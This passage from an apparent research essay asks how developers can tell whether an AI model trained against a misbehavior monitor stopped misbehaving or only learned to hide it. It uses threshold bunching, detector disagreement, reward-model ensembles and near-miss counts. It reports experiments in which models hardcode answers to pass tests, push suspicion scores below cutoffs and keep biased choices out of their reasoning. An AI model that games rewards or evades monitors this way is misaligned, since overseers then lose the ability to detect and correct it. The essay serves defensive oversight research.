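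Both methods were designed for scores that vary continuously, but most language-model monitors return whole numbers. Cattaneo and colleagues point to a test by Frandsen for scores that take only certain values, and say that their own test also works for such scores under additional assumptions. Both tests can also miss movement across the cutoff when as many transcripts cross upward as downward, because the counts on either side may not change.

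### Counting the excess

A more flexible method estimates how many transcripts are in the wrong place. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, use it to study Colombian public contracts, for which the rules are looser below certain values. Applied to a monitor, it has four steps:

1. Count the transcripts at each score.
2. Set aside a window around the threshold, here 60 to 79, where any movement should show.
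3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window and extend it through the window. The curve gives the expected counts.
4. Subtract the expected counts from the observed ones below the threshold to get the excess, and do the reverse above it to get the missing mass.

| Scores | Observed | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 4,600 | 4,000 | 600 too many |
| 70–79 | 900 | 1,500 | 600 too few |

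The two differences match, as they would if 600 transcripts had moved from the 70s to the 60s. They may not match in other cases of concealment. If transcripts had moved down from the 90s, for example, the gap they left would fall outside the window and would also distort the fitted curve.

Chance alone can't explain a difference of 600, because counts around 4,000 normally vary by about 63 in either direction. The fitted curve is a bigger concern. If another curve that fits the outside counts equally well predicts 4,400 and 1,100, the excess shrinks to 200.

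The Colombian results are much less sensitive to such errors. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found 49,631 more contracts than expected in the last five percent below the lower of two legal thresholds. This excess made up 86% of all contracts in that range, compared with 13% in the example. An error of a tenth in the curve would have changed their estimate by less than 2%. Across the 80 combinations of curve and window they tried, the excess stayed between 42,447 and 58,917.

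When an AI can control its score only roughly, the analyst can also model the shape of the cluster. *Causal Inference Under Threshold Manipulation* (Kubota and Sugasawa, 2025) does this for credit-card customers who spend more to qualify for a reward but don't hit the required amount exactly. It estimates the distribution of unaffected spending from data away from the threshold, then treats spending near the threshold as a mixture of affected and unaffected customers. This method suits a noisy monitor better than a test for a jump at the threshold, but the result depends on the distributions the analyst assumes for both groups.

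### The dispute over company earnings

Accounting researchers have argued for more than two decades over what a cluster at a cutoff means. In 1997, Burgstahler and Dichev divided American companies' earnings by their market values so that they could compare large and small firms, and found fewer small losses and more small profits than expected. The usual explanation is that managers who expect a small loss find ways to turn it into a small profit.

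Durtschi and Easton challenged this in 2005 and 2009. They argued that the pattern came from how researchers divided earnings by market value and selected their samples, and from differences between profitable and loss-making firms. When they changed these choices, the jump disappeared.

Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, reply that this shows only that a change in method can eliminate the jump, and gives no evidence that the original method created it. An analysis can also fail to find a jump because it is too weak. A company worth $1 billion can shift its earnings by far more dollars than one worth $10 million, so a histogram that uses the same dollar intervals for both is wrong for at least one. Intervals that are too wide include many companies too far from zero to reach it, while intervals that are too narrow spread out the manipulated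 earnings so that no single interval stands out.

When Burgstahler and Chuk made the intervals proportional to company size, they found significant jumps in earnings not divided by market value for the three largest size groups and inconclusive results for the smallest. This seems to be good evidence against the claim that the division creates the jump. Other work they cite found jumps in earnings measures that managers had an incentive to manage, but none in closely related measures that any fault in the method should have affected equally.

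The same problem can arise with a monitor. Concealment that avoids a flag might lower the misbehavior score by 3 points on one kind of task and by 20 on another, so an analysis that uses a single window for both can miss a cluster that separate analyses would find.

Yim (2014), in *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses*, offers another explanation. In his model, companies move earnings toward the benchmark from both sides, because good years let them put some profit aside for bad ones. In simulations, the density rises very steeply near zero without a jump, but the rise can look like a jump in a histogram. Manipulation still causes the pattern, but it is a different kind from the one most researchers had inferred.

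Gilliam and colleagues reported in 2015 that the pattern had disappeared around 2002, when the Sarbanes–Oxley Act tightened the rules on financial reporting. Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier reexamined this in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity* (2022), using data from 1987 to 2019. Many internet companies that went public in the late 1990s had almost no revenue but very high market values, so their losses were tiny relative to their value. These losses filled the gap just below zero without any other company changing its behavior.

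Among firms with at least $2 million in sales, the decline was gradual and possibly incomplete. In 2010, the number of very small losses was again 41% below expectation. Chardonnens and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support a sudden effect of the law. They could not establish what caused the decline, but they consider it plausible that changes in the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules contributed. From 1995, the exchange gradually stopped treating losses as a reason to remove a company, so a small loss did less harm to a company.

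The decline in the jump at zero suggests that fewer companies were aiming for it. A switch from accounting tricks to other methods, such as delaying expenses, would not by itself remove the jump, because either could still lift reported earnings above zero. Companies may have stopped manipulating earnings or started aiming at something else, such as analysts' forecasts, and the distribution around zero cannot show which. Similarly, if a cluster below a monitor's threshold disappears later in training, the misbehavior may have stopped or moved to lower scores. A new mix of tasks could also hide the cluster, as the internet companies partly hid the gap in small losses.

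### Steep distributions

Yim's steep curve is an example of a problem that more data cannot solve. In *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, Bertanha and Moreira (2016) study bunching in the strict sense, where a positive share of the observations have exactly the same value, such as zero cigarettes smoked per day. They prove that if the density without bunching may be arbitrarily steep, the usual kinds of test have no useful power to detect bunching.

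Suppose a test for bunching may raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the true distribution. If 10% of the observations in a distribution have exactly the same value, that point can be replaced with a smooth but extremely narrow spike containing the same 10%. The new distribution has no bunching in the strict sense, but samples from it look almost exactly the same, so the test must raise an alarm about equally often for both. Any alarm for the new distribution is false, so it can happen at most 5% of the time. The test can therefore detect the real bunching only about 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random in 5% of cases.

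The result applies to tests whose outcome almost never changes when the data change by a tiny amount, which includes most tests used in practice. It need not apply to a test that looks for exact repetitions of a value. But rounding also produces exact repetitions, so such a test is little help with a monitor that returns whole numbers.

Bertanha and Moreira leave open the possibility of valid tests. An analyst can assume a limit on how steep the density may be, but must justify that limit with something other than the test. It may be reasonable to assume that the density of tax returns or company earnings would change gradually without manipulation, but this assumption is poorly suited to monitor scores.

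### Round numbers and rubrics

Language models that give scores favor some numbers over others. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models rate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used much of the scale, while two Qwen models scored most solutions near 10. The choice of scale also affects scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), changing only the range of numbers available to judges lowered the average score on one benchmark by 7.5 points out of 100, after conversion to a common scale.

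Such habits can easily put a cluster of scores just below the threshold. Suppose 3% of clean transcripts score above 70 and another 10% score exactly 70. A threshold of 70 would give a false-positive rate of 13%, so a developer who accepts at most 5% has to raise the threshold to 71. One in ten clean transcripts then scores just below the threshold, even though nobody has trained against the monitor. This is likely whenever a developer sets the threshold by a false-positive rate and the scores cluster at particular values, because the threshold has to go above any cluster that would push the rate over the limit.

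The monitor's instructions can also create a cluster. Ben-Levi and colleagues tell their monitor to use scores from 31 to 74 for a concrete concern and 75 or more only for strong signs of subversion. If an agent exceeds its authority in a way that could plausibly be part of the task, and there is no separate evidence of bad intent, the score "must remain below 75 even if materially harmful." Transcripts that show only a failure or mistake must not score above 30. A monitor that follows these rules must cap many borderline cases at 74 or 30.

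The paper sets its threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate, so the threshold need not be 75. But a developer who used the same rubric with a threshold of 75, the rubric's natural boundary, would probably find scores clustered just below it from the first day. The instructions also tell the monitor to avoid multiples of 5 and 10, which may reduce clustering at round numbers but does not remove the limits at 74 and 30.

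Monitors can also score real attacks too low after recognizing them. Ben-Levi and colleagues ran the basic version of their monitor using six language models, and had another model classify 1,200 cases in which one of the six missed an attack. In 272 of these cases, the monitor described the whole harmful effect and did not accept an innocent explanation, but still gave a score below the threshold. Some such scores may fall just below the threshold because of how the monitor turns its judgment into a number.

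### A better baseline

The same monitor's scores from before training are a better baseline than a smooth curve, because they already contain these heaps and limits, which would look like excess when compared with the curve. Suppose a smooth curve predicts that 4,000 transcripts will score between 60 and 69, and 4,600 do after training. If 4,550 already scored in that range before training, the 4,600 are unremarkable.

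A control run without the penalty is an even better baseline than the model from before training. Training changes a model's style and abilities even without a penalty, and it can make cheating more common, as it did in OpenAI's control run. A comparison with the earlier model mixes these changes with the effect of the penalty. Most of them also occur in a control run, so any difference between the two runs is more likely to come from the penalty. The developer should score both runs with the same frozen version of the monitor on the same tasks.

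The Colombian study shows how well a baseline taken from real data can work. In Colombia, thresholds depend on a public body's budget, so larger bodies have no reason to keep their contracts just below the thresholds for smaller ones. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the larger bodies' contracts from the same year, at the same peso values, as the baseline for the smaller bodies. This baseline reproduced the spikes at round numbers, which a smooth curve would have missed. It gave an excess of 41,165 contracts below the lower threshold, compared with 34,223 from a smooth curve for the same bodies.

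One control run may not be enough, because two runs can differ by chance, as Zhou and Tao's did when only the random seed changed. The usual calculation, which gives the variation of 63 mentioned earlier, treats every transcript as independent, but transcripts from the same run share any habits that arose in it. In the Colombian data, allowing for influences shared by all bodies with the same threshold in the same year made the margin of error at the lower threshold about five times larger. The Colombian excess still exceeded this wider margin, but an excess of 600 might not exceed a similarly widened one, so a developer should check how much the count in the 60s varies between several control runs.

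### Moving the threshold

A more direct way to rule out heaps is to move the threshold and see whether the cluster follows. Colombia's thresholds change every January because the law defines them in multiples of the minimum wage. They rose by between 3.5% and 23% a year from 2010 to 2026, whereas heaps at round numbers of pesos would not have moved.

The cluster moved with the thresholds. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño measure its size relative to the number of contracts expected in an interval whose width is one percent of the threshold. By this measure, the cluster below the lower threshold was 30.8. Using the previous year's threshold, it was −1.3, meaning there was no excess. Public bodies' contracts also clustered only below the threshold for the body's own budget size. The average cluster size was 32.4 at that threshold and −0.9 at the thresholds of other bodies.

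The researchers then looked at contracts to which the thresholds did not apply. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure at any value, showed no excess at the upper threshold. Several other exempt types showed a small excess, mostly at the exact value of the threshold. Officials apparently use that number as a convenient budget figure even when it has no legal effect. From these cases, the researchers estimate that this use of the number accounts for about a tenth of the main effect.

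A developer could train several copies of a model with the penalty starting at 60, 70 and 80, and score all of them with the same monitor. An excess caused by the penalty should appear below a different score each time, while one caused by the rubric or by round numbers should stay at the same score. The monitor's instructions must not mention the threshold, because the rubric's effect would then move with it. This is expensive with a large model, but a developer could try it on a smaller one first.

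Recalculating the excess at other cutoffs after a single run takes almost no work and is still useful. If equally large clusters appear below 50 and 60, where no penalty applied, the cluster below 70 is weak evidence that the penalty had any effect.

### Which transcripts moved?

Even a cluster that moves with the threshold proves only that the penalty affected the scores. The penalty also applies to false alarms, so training can teach a model to do the same honest work in a way that looks less suspicious. The model might explain an unusual command or avoid a harmless shortcut that would raise its score. The 600 transcripts whose scores seem to have moved out of the 70s could all be clean.

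None of these tests can show what caused a jump in scores at the cutoff. Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo (2026), in *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs*, extend McCrary's idea to cutoffs that depend on several scores at once, which would suit a developer who combines monitors. They warn that because a jump can't be traced to a cause by the test alone, it should not automatically count as evidence of deliberate manipulation.

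The Colombian researchers knew what happened to the contracts afterwards, so they could estimate the average outcome among the excess contracts. They took the total for all contracts just below the threshold, subtracted the total expected without bunching, and divided by the number of excess contracts. The contracts bunched below the upper threshold attracted about 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7 for those just above it, and 46% of the bunched contracts grew past that threshold after they were awarded.

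The same subtraction works for a monitor if people read a random sample of transcripts from the band. Suppose their sample implies that 10% of the 4,600 transcripts in the 60s contain misbehavior, or 460, compared with 4% of 4,000, or 160, in the control run. If the other 4,000 transcripts still contain misbehavior at the old rate, the additional 300 cases must be among the 600 excess transcripts, so about half of the excess would be misbehavior. If the reviewers instead found 4% in both runs, the excess would look no worse than ordinary transcripts with those scores, and the case for concealment would be weak. The method requires reviewers who can recognize misbehavior that the monitor scored too low.

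The whole pattern appears to be untested in AI systems. A brief search found no experiment that trained a model against a hard cutoff and reported how many scores fell just below it. OpenAI's March 2025 experiment used a fixed penalty, but its monitor gave only a verdict of hacked or not hacked, so there were no scores to cluster. The same is true of the experiment by Anwar and colleagues. A proper test could use a similar task, with a planted loophole and hidden tests to count the cheating, but with a monitor that returns a number and a penalty threshold that varies between runs.

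## Growing disagreement between detectors

Another way to look for concealment is to add a second detector of a different kind, which may catch misbehavior that the first one misses. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent against a monitor that reads only the agent's reasoning, and keeps a second monitor, which reads only the code, out of training. If the agent stops cheating, both monitors should flag fewer transcripts. But if it only stops writing about its cheating, the first monitor's scores fall while the second's stay high, so the two disagree more and more, whatever kind of penalty the developer used.

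The argument assumes that the held-out monitor could detect the misbehavior before training and still can afterwards. Probes met this condition in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, where their recall stayed high after the reasoning monitor's recall had fallen. But spillover can violate this assumption. For example, when Drori and colleagues penalized a model's output, its reasoning changed too. Disagreement can also grow for reasons unrelated to misbehavior, and some measures of disagreement are much more prone to this than others.

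### Measures of disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the number of transcripts that only one detector flags. The relevant transcripts here are those that only the held-out detector flags, because misbehavior hidden from the trained-against monitor should appear among them.

Cohen's kappa summarizes all the verdicts in one number. Two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree on most transcripts even if their verdicts are unrelated, because both call nearly everything clean. Kappa corrects for this:

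κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of transcripts on which the detectors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) gives an example in which two reviewers agreed on 80% of their decisions but kappa was only 0.375. These figures imply a chance agreement of 68%, so the reviewers' agreement was 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32.

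A correlation compares the detectors' scores instead of their verdicts. Rank correlation, for example, measures how closely two detectors agree on the order of the transcripts. It does not change if one detector starts scoring every transcript 10 points lower.

The variance across detectors measures disagreement about a single transcript. For J detectors with scores s₁ to s_J and average s̄, it is

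D = (1/J) · Σ (s_j − s̄)²

If two detectors give a transcript 0.9 and 0.8, D is 0.0025. If training lowers the first score to 0.2 and leaves the second at 0.8, D rises to 0.09. If both scores fall to 0.2, D is zero. The scores need to be on a common scale, because a detector that uses only the top half of its range will seem to disagree with one that uses all of it.

### Two detectors and 100,000 transcripts

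In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 100,000 transcripts contained misbehavior, and the monitor had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Training cut the number of transcripts it flagged from 2,290 to 679, either because only 200 misbehaving transcripts were left (removal) or because recall had dropped to 9.45% (concealment).

Now add a held-out detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Assume that its errors are independent of the first monitor's, so that within each group, misbehaving or clean, one verdict is no guide to the other. The number of transcripts that only the second detector flags is then

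misbehaving × (1 − first recall) × second recall + clean × (1 − first false-positive rate) × second false-positive rate

- Before training: 2,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 + 98,000 × 0.995 × 0.01 = 160 + 975 = 1,135
- After removal: 200 × 0.10 × 0.80 + 99,800 × 0.995 × 0.01 = 16 + 993 = 1,009
- After concealment: 2,000 × 0.9055 × 0.80 + 98,000 × 0.995 × 0.01 = 1,449 + 975 = 2,424

The same method gives the rest of the table. By the last column, the second detector also misses most of the misbehavior that the first one misses.

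| | Before training | After removal | After concealment from the first detector | After concealment from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1,445 | 149 | 156 | 156 |
| Only the first flags | 845 | 530 | 523 | 523 |
| Only the second flags | 1,135 | 1,009 | 2,424 | 1,156 |
| Neither flags | 96,575 | 98,312 | 96,897 | 98,165 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The number of transcripts that only the second detector flags distinguishes concealment from removal well, as long as that detector keeps its recall. The number falls by 11% to 1,009 after removal and more than doubles to 2,424 after concealment, while chance moves it by only about 30 to 50 in either direction. The transcripts flagged after concealment are also worth reading, because about 60% of them would be real cases, compared with fewer than 2% after removal.

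Kappa does much worse. Before training, the first detector flags 2.29% of transcripts and the second 2.58%. They agree on 1,445 + 96,575 transcripts, or 98.02%. By chance they would agree on 0.0229 × 0.0258 + 0.9771 × 0.9742, or 95.25%. So

κ = (0.9802 − 0.9525) / (1 − 0.9525) = 0.58

After removal, the detectors agree on 98.46% of transcripts, more than before, but chance agreement rises to 98.18% and kappa falls from 0.58 to 0.15. After concealment, agreement is 97.05%, chance agreement is 96.78%, and kappa is 0.09. Most of the fall in kappa happens even if the model has become more honest, so a developer who saw it might wrongly suspect that the model had learned to hide something.

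### Why rarity looks like disagreement

After removal, most flags are false alarms, and the two detectors almost never raise them on the same transcript. The second detector flags only 149 of the 679 transcripts that the first flags. Kappa is low because of this small overlap, even though neither detector has become worse.

Statisticians have discussed this property of kappa since at least 1990. In medicine, *Assessing method agreement for paired repeated binary measurements administered by multiple raters* (2018) describes how kappa drops when a disease is rare, and warns that measuring the same patients repeatedly can make the effect worse. The same property appears in AI evaluation. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five language models judged whether prompts for malicious software asked for code or for knowledge. In four of the prompt collections, the panel's consensus was "code" for all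 or nearly all prompts. The judges' average agreement in these collections ranged from 85% to 99%, but kappa was uninformative, so the paper treats plain agreement as the proper measure there.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in kappa, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes both positions. Gwet objects that the formula for chance agreement uses every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a population whose members are nearly all alike. On either view, kappa cannot be compared across two batches with different prevalence, which is a problem for monitors because the developer is trying to establish whether prevalence has changed.

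Correlations between scores have the same weakness. If errors are independent and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two detectors' scores correlate only because misbehaving transcripts tend to score high on both. With prevalence p and d′ values d₁ and d₂, the correlation is

r = p(1 − p)·d₁d₂ / √[(1 + p(1 − p)·d₁²)(1 + p(1 − p)·d₂²)]

The first detector's d′ falls from 3.86 before training to 1.26 after concealment, if concealment lowers all the misbehaving scores equally. The second detector's d′ stays at 3.17 throughout. The correlation between the detectors falls from 0.19 to 0.07 after concealment and to 0.02 after removal, so treating a falling correlation as a sign of concealment would cast more suspicion on the honest model.

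As expected, the average variance across detectors rises after concealment, by about 3%, and falls after removal, by less than 1%. Both sets of scores are measured in standard deviations above the clean average. However, 98% of the transcripts are clean and add only noise to the average, so the same rise would occur if clean scores became 3% more variable.

### When the second detector misses the same cases

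In the last column of the table, the second detector's recall on the 1,811 misbehaving transcripts that the first one misses has fallen from 80% to 10%. It still flags 181 of them. Adding the 975 false alarms gives 1,156 transcripts flagged only by the second detector, nearly the same as the 1,135 before training. Kappa is 0.15, the same as after removal, but both detectors now miss about 1,630 misbehaving transcripts, compared with 4 after removal.

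A careful developer might notice that 1,156 flags is more than the 1,009 expected under removal. The gap of 147 is too large for chance, but an increase in the second detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.15% would explain it. Reading the flagged cases would help more, since about 16% would be real, compared with 2% under removal. But 16% is close to the 14% before training, so a developer who checked only whether this share had risen would see little change.

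Real detectors often miss the same cases without any training against them. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.18. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping, applied the formula to 21 judges and got about 2.6. In that study, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. A held-out monitor from another family is therefore a better choice, but still far from an independent one.

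### An error that all detectors share

Adding more detectors does not solve the problem, because comparing them cannot reveal an error that all of them make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for judges that rate the quality of responses, and the same proof applies to monitors.

Let q be the score that a transcript deserves. Detector j gives it the score

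s_j = q + b_j + e_j

where b_j is the detector's usual bias on that task and e_j is its error on that particular transcript. The proof has four steps:

1. Pick any amount h for each transcript, positive for some and negative for others, so that h averages zero over the transcripts from a task. (A constant error would belong in b_j.)
2. Let the deserved score be q + h instead of q, and let every detector's error be e_j − h instead of e_j.
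3. Detector j's score is then (q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h), which is still s_j.
4. All the scores are the same as before, so anything the developer computes from them is too, including kappa, correlations and the variance across detectors. Only the truth has changed.

For example, if two detectors both score a transcript at 10 out of 100, the difference between their scores is zero whether the correct score is 10 or 90.

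Afrin and Shihab also show how little disagreement can depend on accuracy. Divide each error into a shared part c and an individual part u_j, all independent, and assume that the detectors have the same usual bias. For J detectors,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

The shared error does not appear in the second formula. Two detectors with a shared error variance of 100 and an individual error variance of 4 have an expected disagreement of only 2, but their average score has an error variance of 102. If they instead had no shared error and an individual error variance of 100, both figures would be 50, so the detectors would disagree more but be more accurate.

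Like a single monitor's histogram, pairs of scores are ambiguous, because misbehaving transcripts may get the same pairs as clean ones. Agreement between detectors therefore doesn't prove that the misbehavior has been removed. Disagreement is a little more informative, because at least one detector must be wrong when their verdicts differ, but the error may be a false alarm.

A developer can solve this problem with a measure of the truth from outside the panel, such as hidden tests. But Afrin and Shihab find that random errors in the outside measure look like errors that all the detectors share, so a noisy check makes a good panel look bad. Two outside measures with independent errors avoid this, because the errors cancel out when the developer combines the two comparisons. In simulations, this method recovered a true variance of 0.625 to within 0.002.

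Disagreement is harder to use as a signal with real models. When Afrin and Shihab used language models from two different families as the outside measures, the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the panel's error for the mathematics task, but with 80 pairs of responses the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

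### Earlier evidence from reward models

Researchers compared trained-against and held-out scorers before misbehavior monitors were common. Those scorers were reward models. Developers train a reward model on human preferences to score how much people would like a response, then use the score as the reward when training a language model. A high score is good here, but the problem is similar, because the language model can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. An obvious defense is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines.

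*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early comparison by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate halves of a set of human preferences. They used one to train a language model and the other to measure the results. Both reward models' scores rose, but they diverged as the language model moved away from its starting point.

Disagreement within an ensemble grows too. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. As a language model learned to maximize their average score, the variance among their scores almost tripled. When a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately wrong, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times.

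Coste and colleagues also tried a reward that subtracted a penalty for disagreement. With the wrong labels, variance then rose by only about 20%. The penalty made training more reliable, as measured by a much larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. But the developer can no longer use disagreement as an independent sign, because training rewards the language model for keeping it low. A held-out monitor loses its value in the same way if the developer adds its disagreement with the first monitor to the penalty.

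To study why disagreement grows, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, using five versions of a base model that differed only in the random seed of their original training. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but as a language model trained on one of them, their rankings of its summaries increasingly diverged. The rankings differed more between reward models built on different base versions, and agreement fell most when training let the language model move furthest from its starting point.

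They argue that the preference data do not determine how a reward model should score unfamiliar text, so reward models that agree on familiar text can disagree when training changes the writing. Monitors can disagree for the same reason. If a model adopts a new style or starts to use new tools, two detectors that have never scored such transcripts may disagree even if the model does nothing wrong.

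Some of the worst exploits caused no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five that every member of the ensemble rewarded. A chat assistant learned to answer in lists about half the time, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and they became short and left out numbers in another task where the goal was factual accuracy. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but they can all make the same error on text far from their training data, so their disagreement tends to understate the uncertainty there. Training can push a language model toward producing such text.

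Later work gives mixed results on whether more scorers help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model on new preferences over four rounds. When the reward models were small, averaging those from all rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one alone, but averaging helped more with larger models. They also compared the full distribution of scores from the reward model used in training with that from a larger model standing in for human judgment. Late in each round, the two distributions diverged in ways that their averages did not capture. The same could happen with two monitors, whose average scores may stay close while one begins to miss a small group of serious cases.

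### Training against one detector with five held out

Reward models measure quality, so they are only an analogy for misbehavior monitors. In an experiment from July 2026, researchers tested monitors directly by training Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on short programming problems. As in Zhou and Tao's experiment, the model could earn its reward by hardcoding the answer to a visible test. Honest training never got the model past a score of about 60%, so it had a strong incentive to cheat. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew with one detector's suspicion score, and they varied the strength of the penalty between runs.

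The study used six detectors. Four were monitors based on two language models, each with one version that read only the output and another that also read the reasoning. The weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, had an AUROC of 0.90 on example hacks, and the stronger, DeepSeek's chat model, had 0.99. The other two detectors were probes, one for deception in general and one for reward hacking on this kind of problem.

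A frozen copy of the original model read each transcript, and the probes scored that copy's activations instead of those of the model in training. A probe could therefore get worse only if the text had changed. This setup excludes the effect of any change in how the trained model represents deception internally, though such a change could also defeat a probe in practice.

The researchers measured evasion by the average score of hacks and degradation by d′. For the averages, they used only runs in which the model's hack rate exceeded 10% at some point.

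The stronger monitor was very hard to evade. Hacking persisted after training against it only when the penalty was very low, and the hacks that lowered its score often lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.9. Evasion of the weaker monitor was more common and also worked against its other version. Training against either language model also slightly lowered the probes' scores on hacks. Training against a probe sometimes lowered the language models' scores, but less often and with wide margins of error.

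Most detectors' d′ fell slightly even in control runs, probably because the model hacked more as training went on and its transcripts no longer resembled the early ones. The researchers subtracted this effect from the other results and found that training against the stronger monitor had made most of the other detectors better at separating hacks from honest work. Training against the weaker monitor had degraded the probes. Training against a probe had strongly degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps even more than it degraded the other probe.

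Two detectors may not be safely independent even if one reads text and the other uses activations. The researchers say they could not have predicted whether training against one kind would help or harm the other.

Whether disagreement grows seems to depend on which monitor is used in training. If the weaker monitor is used in training and the stronger one is held out, disagreement should grow, as the argument predicts, because hacks that get past the weaker monitor still score high on the stronger one. If the roles are reversed, disagreement may not grow, because in the few cases where hacks lowered the stronger monitor's score, the weaker monitor's score fell at least as much. The held-out monitor would then also miss the misbehavior. This last prediction is an extrapolation, since hacks never lowered the stronger monitor's score by much.

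The monitors' average scores also moved together more closely than their d′ values did. If that holds generally, held-out monitors are more prone to evasion than to degradation. Their flags at the old threshold could then fall along with the first monitor's, making it look as if the misbehavior had been removed. The researchers therefore recommend recalibrating held-out monitors after training, although they are unsure how seriously to take the difference.

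### A run in which honest work looked suspicious

In one run against the weaker monitor, where both monitors read the reasoning and the output, the stronger monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, its recall at a 5% false-positive rate would have dropped from 98% to about 35%.

This happened because the model had begun to praise its own code at great length, in honest solutions as well as hacks, and the stronger monitor began to give the honest solutions high scores too. Its scores for hacks had not fallen. The weaker monitors instead gave hacks scores of almost zero and could no longer tell them from honest work. The probes also could no longer separate the two groups at all, because they now scored everything as suspicious.

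In this run, the weaker and stronger monitors would have disagreed more and more, and the model did conceal misbehavior from the weaker one. But the number of transcripts flagged only by the stronger monitor would have overstated the concealment, because many of them would have been honest solutions. If the model had praised its code in the same way without hacking, the disagreement could still have grown.

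The researchers did a few dozen training runs, all with one starting model in one environment. They advise against putting much confidence in any single correlation between detectors, and they cannot explain why a detector sometimes degraded less when they trained against it than when they trained against another. They are more confident in the general finding that training against one detector can damage others. The damage usually built up gradually, so a developer who checks the held-out detectors only at the end might learn too late that they had stopped working.

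### Concealment on tasks outside training

Another 2026 experiment tested whether concealment stays limited to the tasks used in training, in which case monitors would still work on new ones. It used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four kinds of multiple-choice task. Each prompt leaked some information, such as a grader's scores or the user's own opinion, and told the model to ignore it, but training rewarded the answer that the leaked information favored. The researchers trained the models on three of the tasks at a time, along with ordinary exam questions, then tested them on the fourth and on a set of medical questions in which a user held a false and dangerous belief.

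In some runs, the penalty applied to reasoning that mentioned the leaked information. On the unseen tasks, the models kept choosing the favored answers, but the reasoning monitor flagged almost none of them. In other runs, the penalty applied only to the summary the model wrote for the user after its reasoning. The reasoning stopped revealing the behavior in these runs too, including on the medical questions. The spillover that Drori and colleagues found therefore also occurs on tasks outside training.

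The second result is a direct problem for the disagreement argument. The summary monitor was used in training and the reasoning monitor was not, so a developer might well have used the reasoning monitor as the held-out check. Both monitors would have detected little misbehavior on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, even though the misbehavior continued.

The evidence is limited, however. The published curves are the clearest examples from four runs, and the models all belong to one family. The training prompts marked the leaked information with special formatting. When the researchers put it in ordinary prose instead, the effect in Qwen3-8B was weaker and carried over to only two of the four held-out tasks. The models also did not need to reason to pick the favored answer. Misbehavior that takes several steps of planning may be harder to leave out of the reasoning, so a held-out reasoning monitor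 might keep more of its recall.

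## Fewer near misses

A developer without a reliable held-out monitor can still look at the scores the first monitor gave to transcripts it did not flag. If near misses, the transcripts that scored just below the threshold for a flag, almost disappear while the monitor still flags other cases, the model may have learned what looks suspicious and may now avoid anything close to it.

To count near misses, the developer needs a near-miss band, a range of scores just below the threshold. With a threshold of 70, the band might run from 50 to 69. If N(s) is the number of transcripts that score s or higher, then

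near misses per flagged case = (N(50) − N(70)) / N(70)

The ratio of near misses to flags is more useful than the count of near misses, because a developer who scores twice as many transcripts gets about twice as many of both.

The band should be wide enough to allow for noise. In the earlier example of a noisy monitor, a transcript had to average about 62 to avoid a flag in 95% of readings. About 94% of that transcript's readings fall between 50 and 69, but only 59% fall in the 60s. The developer also has to choose the band before seeing the scores, since anyone who tries several bands afterwards can probably find one in which near misses have become less common.

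Air traffic control has a band of this kind, called a "proximity event." *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2009) describes it as a minor loss of separation in which two aircraft still keep at least 90% of the required distance, horizontally or vertically.

### The argument from borderline situations

Suppose a coding agent finds a unit test that is wrong. It might correct the test and explain why, skip it for now, or write odd code that passes it. None of these is clearly cheating, but each looks enough like cheating that a monitor might score it in the 50s or 60s. Training the agent does not change how many tests contain errors, so an agent that has stopped cheating should still encounter them as often as before and sometimes respond ambiguously.

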